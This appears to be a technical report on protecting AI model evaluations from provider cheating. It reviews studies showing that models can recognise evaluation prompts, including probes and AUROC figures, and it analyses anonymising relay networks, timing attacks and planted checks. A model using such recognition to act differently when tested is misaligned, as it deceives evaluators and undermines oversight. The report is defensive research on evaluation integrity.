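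Two of the six groups were private to OpenAI, so keeping the questions secret hadn't made them hard to spot. The model's reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The false alarms largely involved people trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with schoolwork. A student's account might therefore be a good exit for exam questions.

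Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that recognition was less reliable. They asked 12 models to judge 746 records, 413 from benchmarks and 333 from sources meant to represent real use. The models answered up to five either-or questions about each record, such as whether the person asking seemed to already know what a good answer would look like. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

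Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Their work builds on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps.

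GPT-5.2's results at OpenAI correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97 (own calculation). Much of the gap may come from what each study counted as ordinary use. The OpenAI team used ChatGPT conversations and left out traffic from its API and its coding product. Li and colleagues included many coding sessions. In a separate experiment with six models, the judges gave real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5, which means about half of their answers wrongly pointed to a test.

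This suggests that a programming task sent from a developer's account is better hidden than an exam question sent from a chat user's account. But the sessions came from people who chose to publish them, and Li and colleagues warn that their collection is unlikely to match any one provider's traffic.

Both studies also gave the judges more information than a cheating provider would have. The judges saw the whole record, including the answers, whereas a provider deciding which model should answer has only the prompt and any earlier turns. The answers matter a lot. When Li and colleagues cut real coding sessions down to the user's first message and the original model's answer, the average scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. When the judge replaced that answer with one of its own, they fell to between 0.39 and 0.49. The recognition rates for complete records therefore don't show how well a provider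 could do with prompts.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring recognition from the prompt alone. It examined six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. In all six models, a probe at the best layer separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

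An outside evaluator can't run such a probe on a closed model, but the provider can. This costs the provider very little because the model already computes the numbers the probe uses. Asking a large model like GPT-5.2 to judge every query would be much more expensive and could cost more than the provider saves by cheating.

The table shows how much these differences matter if 1,000 tests arrive among a million queries and the provider sends everything it flags to the genuine Llama model. The last two rows assume that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the provider sets the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary queries. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

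| Detector | Tests flagged (of 1,000) | Ordinary queries flagged (of 999,000) | Score the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector (90% of tests, 1% of the rest) | 900 | 9,990 | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2, at the rates Williams and colleagues measured on complete records | About 990 | About 53,700 | 78.0% |
| Detector with AUROC 0.89 | About 280 | 9,990 | 67.1% |
| Detector with AUROC 0.70 | About 60 | 9,990 | 63.7% |

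The cheap model's true score is 62.8%, so a weak detector hardly distorts the result. Under the same assumptions, the hypothetical detector would have an AUROC of about 0.995, higher than any value in these studies. An evaluator who avoids the obvious signs of a test would therefore have a reasonable chance of getting an accurate score, as long as the provider has to judge each query separately.

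### Writing queries that look ordinary

Evaluators can easily remove some signs of a test. One EvalDetectBench task was to build a spreadsheet with a profit-and-loss model, and its prompt ended with "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated that sentence as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical business work. The evaluator could have deleted the sentence without losing anything, unless the test depended on telling the model about the grading.

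Other signs are part of the task itself. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes situations where models are probably not yet used. A model or a provider's filter could reasonably suspect a test from the situation alone, however the prompt is worded.

An evaluator that only wants to know which model is answering can use much plainer questions. Fang, Feng and colleagues designed KBF to do this. Its prompts ask for numerical facts so obscure that the genuine model barely knows them, or repeatedly gets them wrong in the same way. The prompts look harmless, and an auditor can generate a new private set for each audit, so the provider has no published list to match them against.

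KBF's prompts follow a fixed template for each subject, and a single request can contain up to ten questions on the same subject. A provider could learn to look for that pattern. Fang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee against an operator who recognises every question.

The most convincing way to imitate ordinary use is to replay real conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the originals.

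Outsiders don't have a provider's private logs, but they can use public collections. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, present public conversations as a complement to prompts that may be recognisable as tests. WildChat, for example, contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models to predict how often the models would misbehave in real use. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent private data. WildChat therefore gives outsiders a useful but imprecise estimate of these rates.

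WildChat hides a test less well than private logs do, because a provider can match its text as easily as a benchmark's. Its conversations also refer to events and software from 2023 and 2024. An evaluator could instead collect unpublished conversations from consenting users, perhaps the same people who act as exit relays. Real conversations suit tests of everyday quality and common faults. They are less useful for finding rare, dangerous failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

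Evaluators could also hide test queries among decoys. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes a system that groups requests from several users by their general instruction, adds invented prompts as decoys, and sends the shuffled mixture to the provider. The users share the cost of the decoys. The provider has to decrypt some of the contents, which a cheating provider might refuse to do. Evaluators could send decoys through ordinary accounts without the provider's help.

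With the hypothetical detector above, evaluators would need to send 90 ordinary-looking queries for each test, or 45,000 for the 500 tests, to make half of the flagged queries false alarms (own calculation). The detector would still catch 90% of the tests. Decoys are therefore most useful when the provider's response to a flag is expensive, and they do little against a provider that just switches to the genuine model.

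### How a provider can group queries

If a provider can work out that several queries belong together, it can combine weak evidence from all of them. The weakest detector in the table, with an AUROC of 0.70, catches only about 6% of single tests when it flags 1% of ordinary queries. By averaging that detector's scores over 24 queries from the same test, the provider can catch 90% of such groups while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary groups, which matches the strong hypothetical detector in the table (own calculation, assuming that the scores vary independently).

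The simplest way to group queries is by account. In the twenty-evaluator example, each account delivers about 25 of the 500 tests, which is enough to give the test away. Ordinary users' own queries dilute the evidence, but not always enough to hide it. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 queries of her own in a month. The hypothetical detector would flag about 10 of them, give or take 3. If she also forwards 25 tests, it would flag about 33, and her account would stand out. If she forwards only one, the expected number rises from 10 to 10.9, too little to notice (own calculations). Recruiting 500 people who each forward one query is therefore better than recruiting twenty who each forward 25.

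Timing can link accounts to each other. If the evaluators send all 500 queries within an hour, twenty accounts become busy together and then go quiet together. Random delays at the relays blur this pattern but don't remove it. An average delay of eight minutes per relay adds only about 24 minutes over the whole path, so most of the burst would still arrive within about two hours. The provider can see the burst on its own, but it would need a report from a corrupted relay to use the timing to trace the queries to a particular sender.

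Spreading the test over 30 days would be much safer, since each of the twenty accounts would then send less than one test query a day on average (own calculation). But the provider might update its model during the month, and the final score would then mix two versions. A test that must finish quickly needs more exits.

Shared templates can also give a test away. Evaluators often put the same instructions before every question, such as how to format the answer. If a test's 500 queries all begin with the same 200 words, the provider can group them by comparing their openings, even if they arrived by different routes. It then needs to recognise only one of them as a test to identify the rest.

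Providers can already detect prompts that begin with the same text, which lets them save computation by storing and reusing the model's work on that text. Li and colleagues, who reused the same transcripts for several questions, estimated that this would cut their input costs for Anthropic's models by 30–40%. A provider could look for tests by comparing the openings of prompts across accounts in a similar way.

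A long conversation can also give a test away if the evaluator uses a different exit for each turn. Software that talks to a model through an API usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so several accounts would submit the same growing text, which would hardly ever happen in ordinary use. It is safer to keep each conversation on one account and use different accounts for different conversations.

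Test queries that avoid exact repetition can still reveal their author's style. Researchers have used machine learning to identify internet users from their writing, and Pham and colleagues warn that a provider could compare forwarded queries with its older chat logs. An evaluator that has published earlier tests, or run them under its own name, has given the provider samples to compare. The provider may then learn both that a query is a test and who wrote it, even if every relay is honest. Having a model on the evaluator's own computer rewrite the prompts could disguise the style, but it might also change how difficult the questions are.

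The evaluator can also expose itself after the answers arrive. Pham and colleagues describe how a provider could place a watermark in its answers, a statistical pattern in word choice that people don't notice but software can detect. If an evaluator receives answers through relays and then uses its own account with the same provider to have a model grade them, the provider could recognise the watermark and link the anonymous queries to that account. The provider might not need a watermark, since it could search its logs for the same text. The evaluator can avoid this by grading the answers on its own computers or with another company's model.

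Anthropic's experience with distillation shows that spreading traffic across many accounts doesn't always stop a provider from grouping it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with other traffic. Even so, Anthropic reports that it detected a campaign by the Chinese AI company MiniMax while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. To measure that, Anthropic must have attributed a large body of queries to a single customer behind the proxies.

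This is the company's own account of its success, and it doesn't show how many campaigns went unnoticed. Distillation also requires far more queries than a typical test, which gives a provider more data to search for patterns. A test of 500 varied queries, sent over several weeks from 500 different customers' accounts, would be much harder to link together.

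## How corrupted participants weaken anonymity

The four evaluators who secretly work for the provider can report who handed them each packet, when it arrived and where it went next. The provider can compare these reports with its record of which account submitted each query.

Designers of relay networks rely on five assumptions to limit what such reports reveal:

- At least one relay on the path is honest. Otherwise the provider can trace the query all the way back to A. Mavroudis and Elahi (2025), in *LLMix*, call this the anytrust assumption and note that many mix networks depend on it.
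- Only a limited share of the participants are corrupt. As the share grows, paths made up entirely of corrupted relays become common. Ando, Lysyanskaya and Upfal (2020), in *On the Complexity of Anonymous Communication Through Public Networks*, proved their onion routing protocol anonymous for any corrupted share below one half.
- The relays do not collude with the provider. If they do, the provider learns about both ends of a path and can match a packet leaving A with a query arriving from D.
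- Every participant is a separate person or organisation. A provider that can join under many names can control as large a share of the relays as it likes.
- Nobody watches the whole network. Someone who sees the traffic on every link can follow packets without controlling any relay, unless the relays delay and shuffle the packets or add decoys.

The running example breaks the assumption about collusion from the start, so the evaluators' anonymity depends on how well the other four hold.

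### Measuring what the provider still doesn't know

Before any relay reports anything, the provider can rule out its four allies because it knows they wrote none of the 500 queries, which leaves sixteen candidates for each query. Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, likewise count only honest users in the anonymity set.

The size of the set is a poor guide once some candidates become more likely than others. Researchers therefore often use entropy, which takes the probabilities into account. If the provider believes that candidate $i$ wrote the query with probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

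$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, interpret entropy as the number of extra bits of information the attacker needs to identify the sender. Twenty equally likely evaluators give 4.32 bits, and sixteen give exactly 4. If a corrupted relay's report makes the provider 50% sure that evaluator A wrote the query, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other fifteen, the set still has sixteen members, but the entropy falls to 2.95 bits, which is less than eight equally likely candidates would give (own calculations).

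Entropy can mislead too. In *Quantifying and Measuring Anonymity*, Murdoch compares twenty equally likely senders with a group of 101 in which one sender is far more likely than the rest. Both have an entropy of 4.3 bits. The larger group reaches that figure if one sender has a 50% probability and the other hundred have 0.5% each (own calculation), which leaves the main suspect far more exposed than any of the twenty, at 5% each. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) reports the same objection more generally, noting that users who are very unlikely to be the target strongly influence entropy.

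A stricter measure, min-entropy, depends only on the probability of the most likely candidate, $p_{max}$, and equals $-\log_2 p_{max}$. It is 4.32 bits for the group of twenty and 1 bit for the group of 101. *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011) presents min-entropy as a response to the complaint that ordinary entropy describes the average case rather than the worst case for a particular user.

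Díaz and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum. This normalised entropy runs from 0, when the attacker knows the sender, to 1, when all honest users are equally likely. It makes networks of different sizes comparable, but two equally likely candidates score 1, the same as 10,000 would. Díaz and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as an acceptable minimum. That would give little anonymity with two candidates, because the attacker could be 75% sure of one of them.

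An evaluation of anonymity is more informative if it reports both how often timing identifies the sender outright and how much uncertainty about the sender, measured as entropy, remains once partial clues are also counted. *Pisces* (2012) gives both figures for a network that routes messages through social contacts.

### Why one corrupted relay can be enough

Suppose someone uses a relay network like the example's to read a news site that isn't trying to identify them. An attacker who controls four of the relays can compare traffic at both ends of a path only if it controls the first and last relays, which happens on 3.5% of paths (own calculation). When an evaluator tests a model, the attacker is the provider, which already sees every query arrive. It needs only the first relay, so the risk rises to 21%, the same as if each path had only one relay.

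Constantinides and Vassiliou (2026) explain in *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* that if an attacker already suspects two particular parties of communicating, Tor does not aim to stop the attacker from confirming it by comparing their traffic. A provider that knows who the twenty evaluators are has that kind of suspicion about all of them.

Suppose B is corrupt and receives a packet from A. B passes it to C, and half a second later the provider receives a query from D's account. If the 500 queries are spread over an hour, one arrives about every seven seconds, so usually only one query fits the packet's timing.

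B alone couldn't be sure that A wrote the query, but the provider can tell from which relay submitted it. Every path has three relays, so if B had been the middle relay, C would have been the exit and submitted the query. D submitted it, so B was the entry relay and A was the sender.

The provider could identify the writers of about 105 of the 500 queries in this way. For each of the other 395, it would have 14 or 15 candidates left, because it can also rule out any honest relay that it knows was on the path. The average entropy over all 500 queries would be 3.1 bits (own calculations). This is equivalent to about eight equally likely candidates per query, which is misleading because the provider would know who wrote about one query in five.

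The provider also decides when to send an answer and how long to make it. It could send the words with a distinctive timing pattern, and corrupted relays could watch for that pattern on the way back. D can prevent this by collecting the whole answer before returning it in packets of equal size.

Random path lengths make it harder for a corrupted relay to work out its position. In Crowds, a system for anonymous web browsing, each relay forwards a request to another random member with probability $p_f$ and otherwise submits it to the website. Díaz and colleagues give the probability that the member just before the first corrupted relay is the sender as

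$$p = 1 - p_f\,\frac{N - C - 1}{N}$$

for $N$ members, of whom $C$ are corrupt. With twenty members, four of them corrupt, and $p_f = 0.75$, the probability is 44% (own calculation). The formula doesn't account for timing, which might show roughly how many relays came afterwards. Crowds also lets every relay read the request, which would be a high price for evaluators with confidential questions.

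### What delays and batches protect

If the relays hold packets long enough and shuffle them with others, a corrupted entry relay can no longer tell which query came from A. The provider then needs all three relays to be corrupt, which happens for only 0.4% of queries. But if the evaluators choose a fresh random path for each of the 500 queries, the chance that the provider traces at least one is

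$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{500} \approx 87\%$$

Each of the sixteen honest evaluators writes about 31 queries. If A's queries all share a template, a provider that traces one of them to A can attribute the other 30 or so to A as well.

The benefit of delays shrinks quickly as the number of corrupted participants grows. The table gives the average number of queries, out of 500, that the provider can trace (own calculations).

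| Corrupted participants (of 20) | Traced if timing works | Traced if delays hide the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 0 |
| 4 | 105 | 2 |
| 6 | 158 | 10 |
| 9 | 237 | 43 |

Delays also conflict with spreading a test over 30 days, which makes it less conspicuous in the provider's logs but leaves the relays almost empty. Only one query would enter the network every 86 minutes, and a relay that waited for ten packets would take four days to fill a batch (own calculations). Evaluators who want to test slowly would need decoys to keep the relays busy.

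A full batch doesn't hide a packet if the attacker sent all the others. Serjantov and Danezis call this the n−1 attack. If an honest relay waits for ten packets, the corrupted participants can send it nine of their own and let A's complete the batch. They recognise their nine when the batch leaves, so the remaining one must be A's. An attacker who repeats this at every honest relay on the path can follow A's query to the end. The attacker has to hold packets back to isolate one, so one defence is to give each packet a time window and discard it if it arrives late.

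Corrupted relays can also learn something by discarding packets, and delays do not prevent this. Ando and colleagues give the example of an attacker who suspects that Alice is writing to Bob, drops everything she sends, and checks whether Bob stops receiving messages. Evaluators are vulnerable if they use a public set of questions, because the provider knows which questions to expect. If B discards the packets it gets from A and certain questions never arrive, A probably sent them.

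Ando and colleagues' remedy is to send many copies of each message along separate routes and let pairs of copies merge on the way. If the attacker drops some copies early on, fewer pairs merge later, so the number that arrives stays about the same. They also proved that an onion routing protocol needs this kind of extra traffic to be anonymous against such an attacker and still cope with lost packets. The number of packets per participant has to grow faster than the logarithm of the security parameter, which determines how small the attacker's advantage must be. Their protocol runs in synchronised rounds in which everyone sends one message and receives one, so evaluators couldn't use it unchanged for a test that sends every query to one provider.

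### Keeping the same entry relay

According to Constantinides and Vassiliou, Tor users pick a small set of entry relays, typically three, and reuse it for a long time instead of choosing a new relay for every path. They do this because each new choice is another chance to pick a corrupted relay.

In the first case, the provider can use timing to trace any query that enters through a corrupted relay. An evaluator who sends 31 queries through fresh random entry relays has a 99.9% chance of using a corrupted one at least once, so the provider would probably identify all sixteen evaluators. If each evaluator instead picks one entry relay and keeps it, each has a 21% chance of picking a corrupted one, which lets the provider trace all 31 of that evaluator's queries. Otherwise, the provider can trace none of them by this method. The provider traces 105 queries on average either way, but with fixed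 relays they come from three or four evaluators (own calculations).

A fixed entry relay is therefore better when one traced query causes most of the harm, as when an evaluator's queries share a template. It is worse for an evaluator who could tolerate a few traced queries but not the exposure of a whole test. Either way, at least one member of the group is almost certain to be exposed, because the chance that all sixteen choose an honest entry relay is only 2%.

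If delays hide the timing, the benefit of fixing relays depends on how many evaluators write the queries. For one evaluator who writes all 500, fixing the entry relay reduces the chance that the provider traces at least one query from 87% to 21%, and fixing the middle relay too reduces it to 3.5%. When sixteen evaluators share the work, fixing only the entry relays reduces the chance from 87% to about 80%, because sixteen separately chosen relays are more likely to include a corrupted one (own calculations). Fixing the exit relay too would lower the risk further, but it would send all of an evaluator's queries through one account, where the provider could more easily recognise them as a test.

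In a small group, a fixed entry relay can also help the provider link a sender's queries. With sixteen senders and twenty possible entry relays, many relays would serve only one sender or none. If a corrupted middle relay reports that several queries came through the same entry relay, the provider can guess that the same evaluator wrote them, even though the entry relay is honest and reveals nothing.

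Long-lived paths also give an observer time to work out which relay comes next. Constantinides and Vassiliou demonstrated this on the live Tor network against an onion service, a server that people can reach only through Tor. They contacted the service repeatedly, recorded the addresses that the monitored relay sent traffic to each time, and kept only those that appeared in every attempt. When a single address remained, they had identified the next relay and could repeat the process from there. Over six runs, each step took between 3 and 285 attempts. They attacked only their own service and had it route traffic through their own relays, so the experiment shows that the elimination works but not how easily an outsider could monitor the right relays.

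The same elimination could expose an evaluator. Suppose the provider can tell that several queries come from the same sender and can see which evaluators are online when each one arrives. If every other evaluator is online half the time, then after four queries sent on separate occasions, on average only about one of the other fifteen honest evaluators would remain a suspect (own calculation). Fang and colleagues argue that PlanetServe resists this kind of attack because it treats each series of prompts as independent, so users have no lasting pseudonym to track. But if a test uses a recognisable template, the provider can link its queries by the template instead.

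Entropy figures usually describe single messages, so they miss the gradual loss of anonymity over many messages. To measure this loss, Mavroudis and Elahi trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on simulated mix network traffic and used it to work out which of two users was regularly writing to a given recipient. Privacy fell as the number of observed messages grew, and mixing methods with similar average delays differed in how much they revealed. Evaluators choosing between these methods would therefore need to compare them over a whole test, not one query at a time.

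### PlanetServe's simulations

Fang and colleagues used normalised entropy to measure anonymity in a simulated network of 10,000 users. With 5% of users corrupt, PlanetServe scored 0.965 and onion routing 0.954. Garlic cast, an earlier design that also splits messages into cloves but finds its paths by random walks, scored 0.903. These scores correspond to about 7,200, 6,500 and 4,100 equally likely senders (own calculations).

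In their model, the corrupted users guess that whoever passed a clove to them, or to the first in an unbroken chain of them, is the sender. If the paths contain $L$ relays and a share $f$ of users is corrupt, each guess is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{L + 1 - fL}$$

Recovering a message takes three paths of three relays, so $L = 9$, and a guess has about a 10% chance of being right. Averaged over random paths, the model reproduces the published score of 0.965. It gives about 0.93 when 10% of users are corrupt, 0.85 at 20% and 0.77 at 30%. At the running example's 20%, the provider is in effect choosing among about 2,500 equally likely senders (own calculations). On this measure, a large network can tolerate many corrupt users.

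But this analysis assumes that corrupted relays know nothing about the prompt. If the model node colludes with them, it can give them the prompt, the addresses of the sender's proxies and the cloves. PlanetServe's relays forward cloves without encrypting them again, so a corrupted entry relay could look for an exact match between a clove it forwarded and one the model node received, even if the cloves were delayed.

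The sender uses four paths, which gives the attacker four chances of controlling an entry relay. If 5% of users are corrupt, at least one of the four entry relays is corrupt for 18.5% of senders. A sender who used a single onion path would face a 5% risk, even if the provider could match timing perfectly. PlanetServe's small advantage over onion routing becomes a large disadvantage when the provider is the attacker. With 20% of users corrupt, PlanetServe's figure rises to 59%, and in the group of twenty evaluators it would be 65% (own calculations). PlanetServe could prevent exact matches by having each relay encrypt the clove again with a fast cipher, but timing would still be a problem.

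Fang and colleagues also simulated how well PlanetServe keeps prompts confidential from the relays. Corrupted relays can read a prompt if they sit on enough of its paths and can work out which cloves belong together. When 10% of users were corrupt and could try every combination of cloves, the confidentiality score fell to 0.88 for PlanetServe and 0.73 for garlic cast. When they couldn't, both designs kept almost all prompts confidential. This confidentiality protects test questions from the relays but not from the provider.

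### False identities and the verification committee

Calculations based on a share of corrupted participants are only as reliable as the rules for admitting participants. In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many names. Suppose the twenty evaluators let anyone join, and the provider, which already controls four of them, adds twenty invented organisations. It then controls 24 of 40 participants, the entry relay on 62% of paths, and all three relays on 22%. The anonymity set appears to double from 20 to 40 participants, or from 4.32 to 5.32 bits, but the provider still has only sixteen honest candidates to consider, or 4 bits (own calculations).

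PlanetServe checks the credentials of the organisations that run its verification nodes, but a new user registers only a network address and a public key. In a network with 10,000 honest users, an attacker would need 2,500 false ones to control 20% of all users (own calculation). That might be cheap for a large company. Vetting the members of a closed group makes false identities harder to create, but a genuine organisation could still join and secretly work for the provider.

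Fang and colleagues separately assume that at most $f$ of the verification committee's $N = 3f + 1$ members are corrupt. The committee signs the list of users from which senders choose their relays, so it has to agree on one list even if some members lie or don't respond.

The limit follows from two requirements. The committee must be able to decide with $N - f$ signatures, because it can't wait for members who may never answer. It must also never approve two contradictory lists. Any two groups of $N - f$ members share at least $N - 2f$ members, and at least one of these must be honest, because an honest member won't sign both lists. That requires $N - 2f > f$, so the smallest possible committee has $3f + 1$ members.

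If one of four members is a liar, for example, a decision takes three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so two different lists could both be approved only if an honest member signed both. If one of three members is a liar and a decision takes two signatures, the liar could sign one list with the first honest member and a different list with the second. A newcomer might then receive a list made up mostly of the provider's accomplices.

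If all twenty evaluators sat on the committee, it could tolerate six corrupted members, so the four in the example would be within the limit. A committee of seven drawn at random could tolerate two, and would have a 10% chance of exceeding that limit by including three or four of the provider's allies (own calculations). Staying within the limit protects only the committee's decisions, and a single corrupted member can still leak the upcoming test prompts.

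### Participants that only look independent

The provider may have influence over participants who don't think they work for it. Suppose five of the honest evaluators depend on grants from a foundation the provider finances. The foundation may never ask them for anything, but if it made access to their relay logs a condition of the next grant, the number of corrupted participants could rise from four to nine at once. With delays in place, the average number of traced queries would increase from 2 to 43, as in the last row of the earlier table.

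To guard against shared control, Tor never puts two relays from the same declared family or the same subnet (a block of neighbouring network addresses) on one path. Evaluators could apply a similar rule to owners and funders. If all four corrupted participants had the same known owner, a path could contain at most one of them, so the provider could never control all three relays. The rule wouldn't reduce the 21% risk of a corrupted entry relay when timing works. It also works only if the evaluators know about the connection, which participants who secretly work for the provider have good reason to hide.

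Hosting companies can observe relays on their servers without the operators' cooperation. They can see when packets enter and leave a customer's machine without decrypting anything. Some AI providers also rent out servers, including Google, which develops the Gemini models.

Suppose six of the sixteen honest evaluators run their relays on the provider's cloud. Counting its four allies, the provider could then watch ten of the twenty participants. An evaluator hosted elsewhere would have a 53% chance of choosing an entry relay the provider can watch, up from 21% (own calculation). The six hosted there would be worse off, because the provider could see them send packets they hadn't received from anyone else. Using this information against customers would be a serious breach of trust and might be illegal, but evaluators can avoid the risk by hosting their relays elsewhere.

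Joining a much larger network such as Tor wouldn't remove the problem of concentrated hosting. Ando and colleagues cite research from 2015 that found a third of Tor's relays in six autonomous systems, which are networks each run by a single operator. Constantinides and Vassiliou found that in November 2025, about 75% of the weight Tor uses to select relays belonged to relays in the fourteen member countries of an intelligence-sharing alliance that includes the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. They make no claim about what these governments can or do observe.

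The traditional assumption is an attacker who watches the whole network but never interferes. Murdoch considers this both too strong and too weak, because few attackers see everything and even weak ones can interfere. An AI provider is likewise unlikely to see every link between twenty evaluators in different countries, but it can choose when to send its answers, pay for extra relays and make corrupted relays drop packets. For evaluators, choosing entry relays outside the provider's reach is probably more urgent than defending against an observer who sees everything.

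## Catching relays and evaluators that misbehave

Corrupted participants can spoil the test as well as report what they see. Relays that carry only encrypted packets, like B and C in the example, can lose, delay or damage a query, but they can't turn it into a different one. D can substitute a different query because it reads the original and passes back the answer.

| Fault | Who can commit it | What evaluator A notices |
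|---|---|---|
| Dropping a query or an answer | Any relay | No answer arrives |
| Delaying it | Any relay | The answer is late |
| Altering a query or an answer | The exit relay | Usually nothing |
| Inventing an answer | The exit relay | Usually nothing |
| Sending the query to another model | The exit relay | Perhaps an odd score |
| Reporting false results to the group | Any evaluator | Usually nothing |

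The table omits leaking because it leaves every message intact, but leaking can still show up in the scores. If D warns the provider about test queries and the provider answers them with the genuine model, queries sent through D will score higher than the rest. In the Llama 3 example, they would score about 78%, compared with about 63% for queries from honest exits. With 25 queries per exit, chance moves each score by about 10 points, which could hide the gap. With 200 per exit, chance moves each score by about 3.4 points, so the gap would be clear, but the test would need 4,000 queries (own calculations).

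### Why blaming a relay can expose the sender

Suppose A's query disappears. A knows which relays it chose, but not which of them dropped the packet. If A complains to the group, it reveals that it sent the query, and four of the people listening work for the provider. If A says nothing, the relay can drop another packet.

*SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) shows how much anonymity a network must give up to assign blame along a path. Its network, Seldom, is based on Tor but lets a consortium of trusted organisations identify a user after approving a police request. Each relay encrypts a record of who passed it the connection, along with the previous relay's encrypted record. The consortium decrypts these layers one at a time, starting at the exit, and checks the signatures in each. A failed check points to the relay that supplied false data.

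In the twenty-evaluator example, checking D's record would reveal C, checking C's would reveal B, and only checking B's would reveal A. The Seldom system lets only the police see the layer that reveals A, but evaluators have no similar outsider they all trust. The signatures also prove only who passed on the connection, so they wouldn't show whether D altered the question.

### Signed answers and repeated queries

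PlanetServe's model nodes sign each answer together with the original prompt, so the signature no longer matches if a relay changes either. This catches altered and invented messages without revealing who sent the query, and the evaluator can give the signed answer to someone else as evidence. Signing doesn't catch missing answers, and a dishonest operator can still sign the output of a cheaper model.

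A commercial provider would have to add such signatures itself. If it doesn't, D could use TLSNotary, as ProxyGPT's volunteers do, to prove what the provider's server sent. At two minutes per query, proofs for all 500 would take almost 17 hours, or 50 minutes for each of the twenty exits (own calculations). That is slow for a chat but acceptable for most tests.

Without proofs, A can send the same query through two separate paths and compare the answers. This works best for multiple-choice questions, since a model often words a longer answer differently each time. If the answers disagree, A needs a third path to decide which exit to suspect. Even with three random exits, there is a 10% chance that at least two work for the provider and can agree on the same false answer.

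Repeating a query also gives the provider more chances to find its sender. If timing attacks work, a corrupted entry relay can expose A, and the risk of using one rises from 21% with one path to 39% with two and 53% with three (own calculations). The provider may also notice identical questions arriving from different accounts. A should repeat only a small sample of its queries, preferably ones that would do little harm if traced.

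### Planted checks

A planted check is a query whose correct answer the sender already knows. Evaluators mix these checks with real test queries to see which exit relays return wrong answers. The sender can later publish the check's whole path because the query was never part of a confidential test. This avoids most of the conflict between identifying misbehaving relays and preserving anonymity.

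If an exit alters 5% of messages at random, the chance that 60 checks catch it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{60} \approx 95\%$$

Sixty checks on each of the twenty exits would add 1,200 queries to a 500-query test. To have the same chance of detecting an exit that alters only 1% of messages, the evaluator would need 299 checks (own calculations).

The formula assumes that an unaltered check never fails. Suppose the model itself gets 2% of the checks wrong. Evaluators could then accuse an exit only after four failures out of 60, but they would still wrongly accuse about 3% of honest exits and would catch only 60% of those that alter 5% of messages (own calculations). Checks therefore need questions that the model answers very reliably and that still look like the rest of the test.

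*Sharing in a Trustless World* (Nguyen, Asghar and colleagues, 2021) describes DataRing, a system that uses hidden checks when organisations run statistical queries on one another's data. The system's servers already know a small random sample of each organisation's records, for example because the law required the organisation to hand them over, but the organisation doesn't know which records these are. It first submits an encrypted sample of its data, which the servers compare with the records they know. Later, it has to answer test queries hidden among the real ones.

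An organisation with 500,000 records had to draw its sample from at least 97.15% of its true data to have a 95% chance of passing the first check. DataRing also encrypts the queries, so the organisation answering them can't pick out the tests. An exit relay can cheat more easily because it can read each prompt and behave well whenever it suspects a check.

### Relays that drop queries on purpose

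Corrupted relays can trace more senders by dropping the queries they can't trace, so that the sender tries again along a new path. Danner, DeFabbia-Kane and colleagues (2013) modelled this attack on Tor in *Effectiveness and Detection of Denial of Service Attacks in Tor*. In their model, attackers who dropped connections ended up controlling both ends of about 2.5 times as many connections as attackers who only watched.

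Corrupted middle and exit relays can help the provider trace queries by dropping everything that entered through an honest relay. In the twenty-evaluator example, this raises the share of delivered queries that the provider can trace by timing from 21% to 31%, or from 105 to about 155 of the 500 (own calculations). The attack relies on senders choosing a new entry relay after each failure, so it delays an evaluator who keeps using an honest entry relay but doesn't expose them.

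To find the relays responsible, Danner and colleagues choose two relays as the ends of a path and try each remaining relay in the middle:

- If some probes get through and others fail, both ends are honest and the relays that failed in the middle are corrupt.
- If every probe gets through, the attackers control both ends, or there are no attackers.
- If every probe fails, the tester rearranges the relays and repeats the procedure.

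For paths of three relays, they proved that this finds every corrupted relay with at most three probes per relay, so twenty participants would need at most 60. The proof assumes that attackers drop every connection they can't trace and no others, and that honest relays never fail.

Honest relays sometimes fail, so a tester has to repeat each probe and count it as failed only if every attempt fails. Danner and colleagues took 45% as an upper estimate, based on their measurements of Tor, for the share of paths that fail by accident. They calculated that 21 attempts per probe would be enough for 2,500 relays. With twenty institutional servers that each fail 3% of the time, four attempts per probe would give a better than 99% chance of judging every server correctly and would take at most 240 attempts in total (own calculations).

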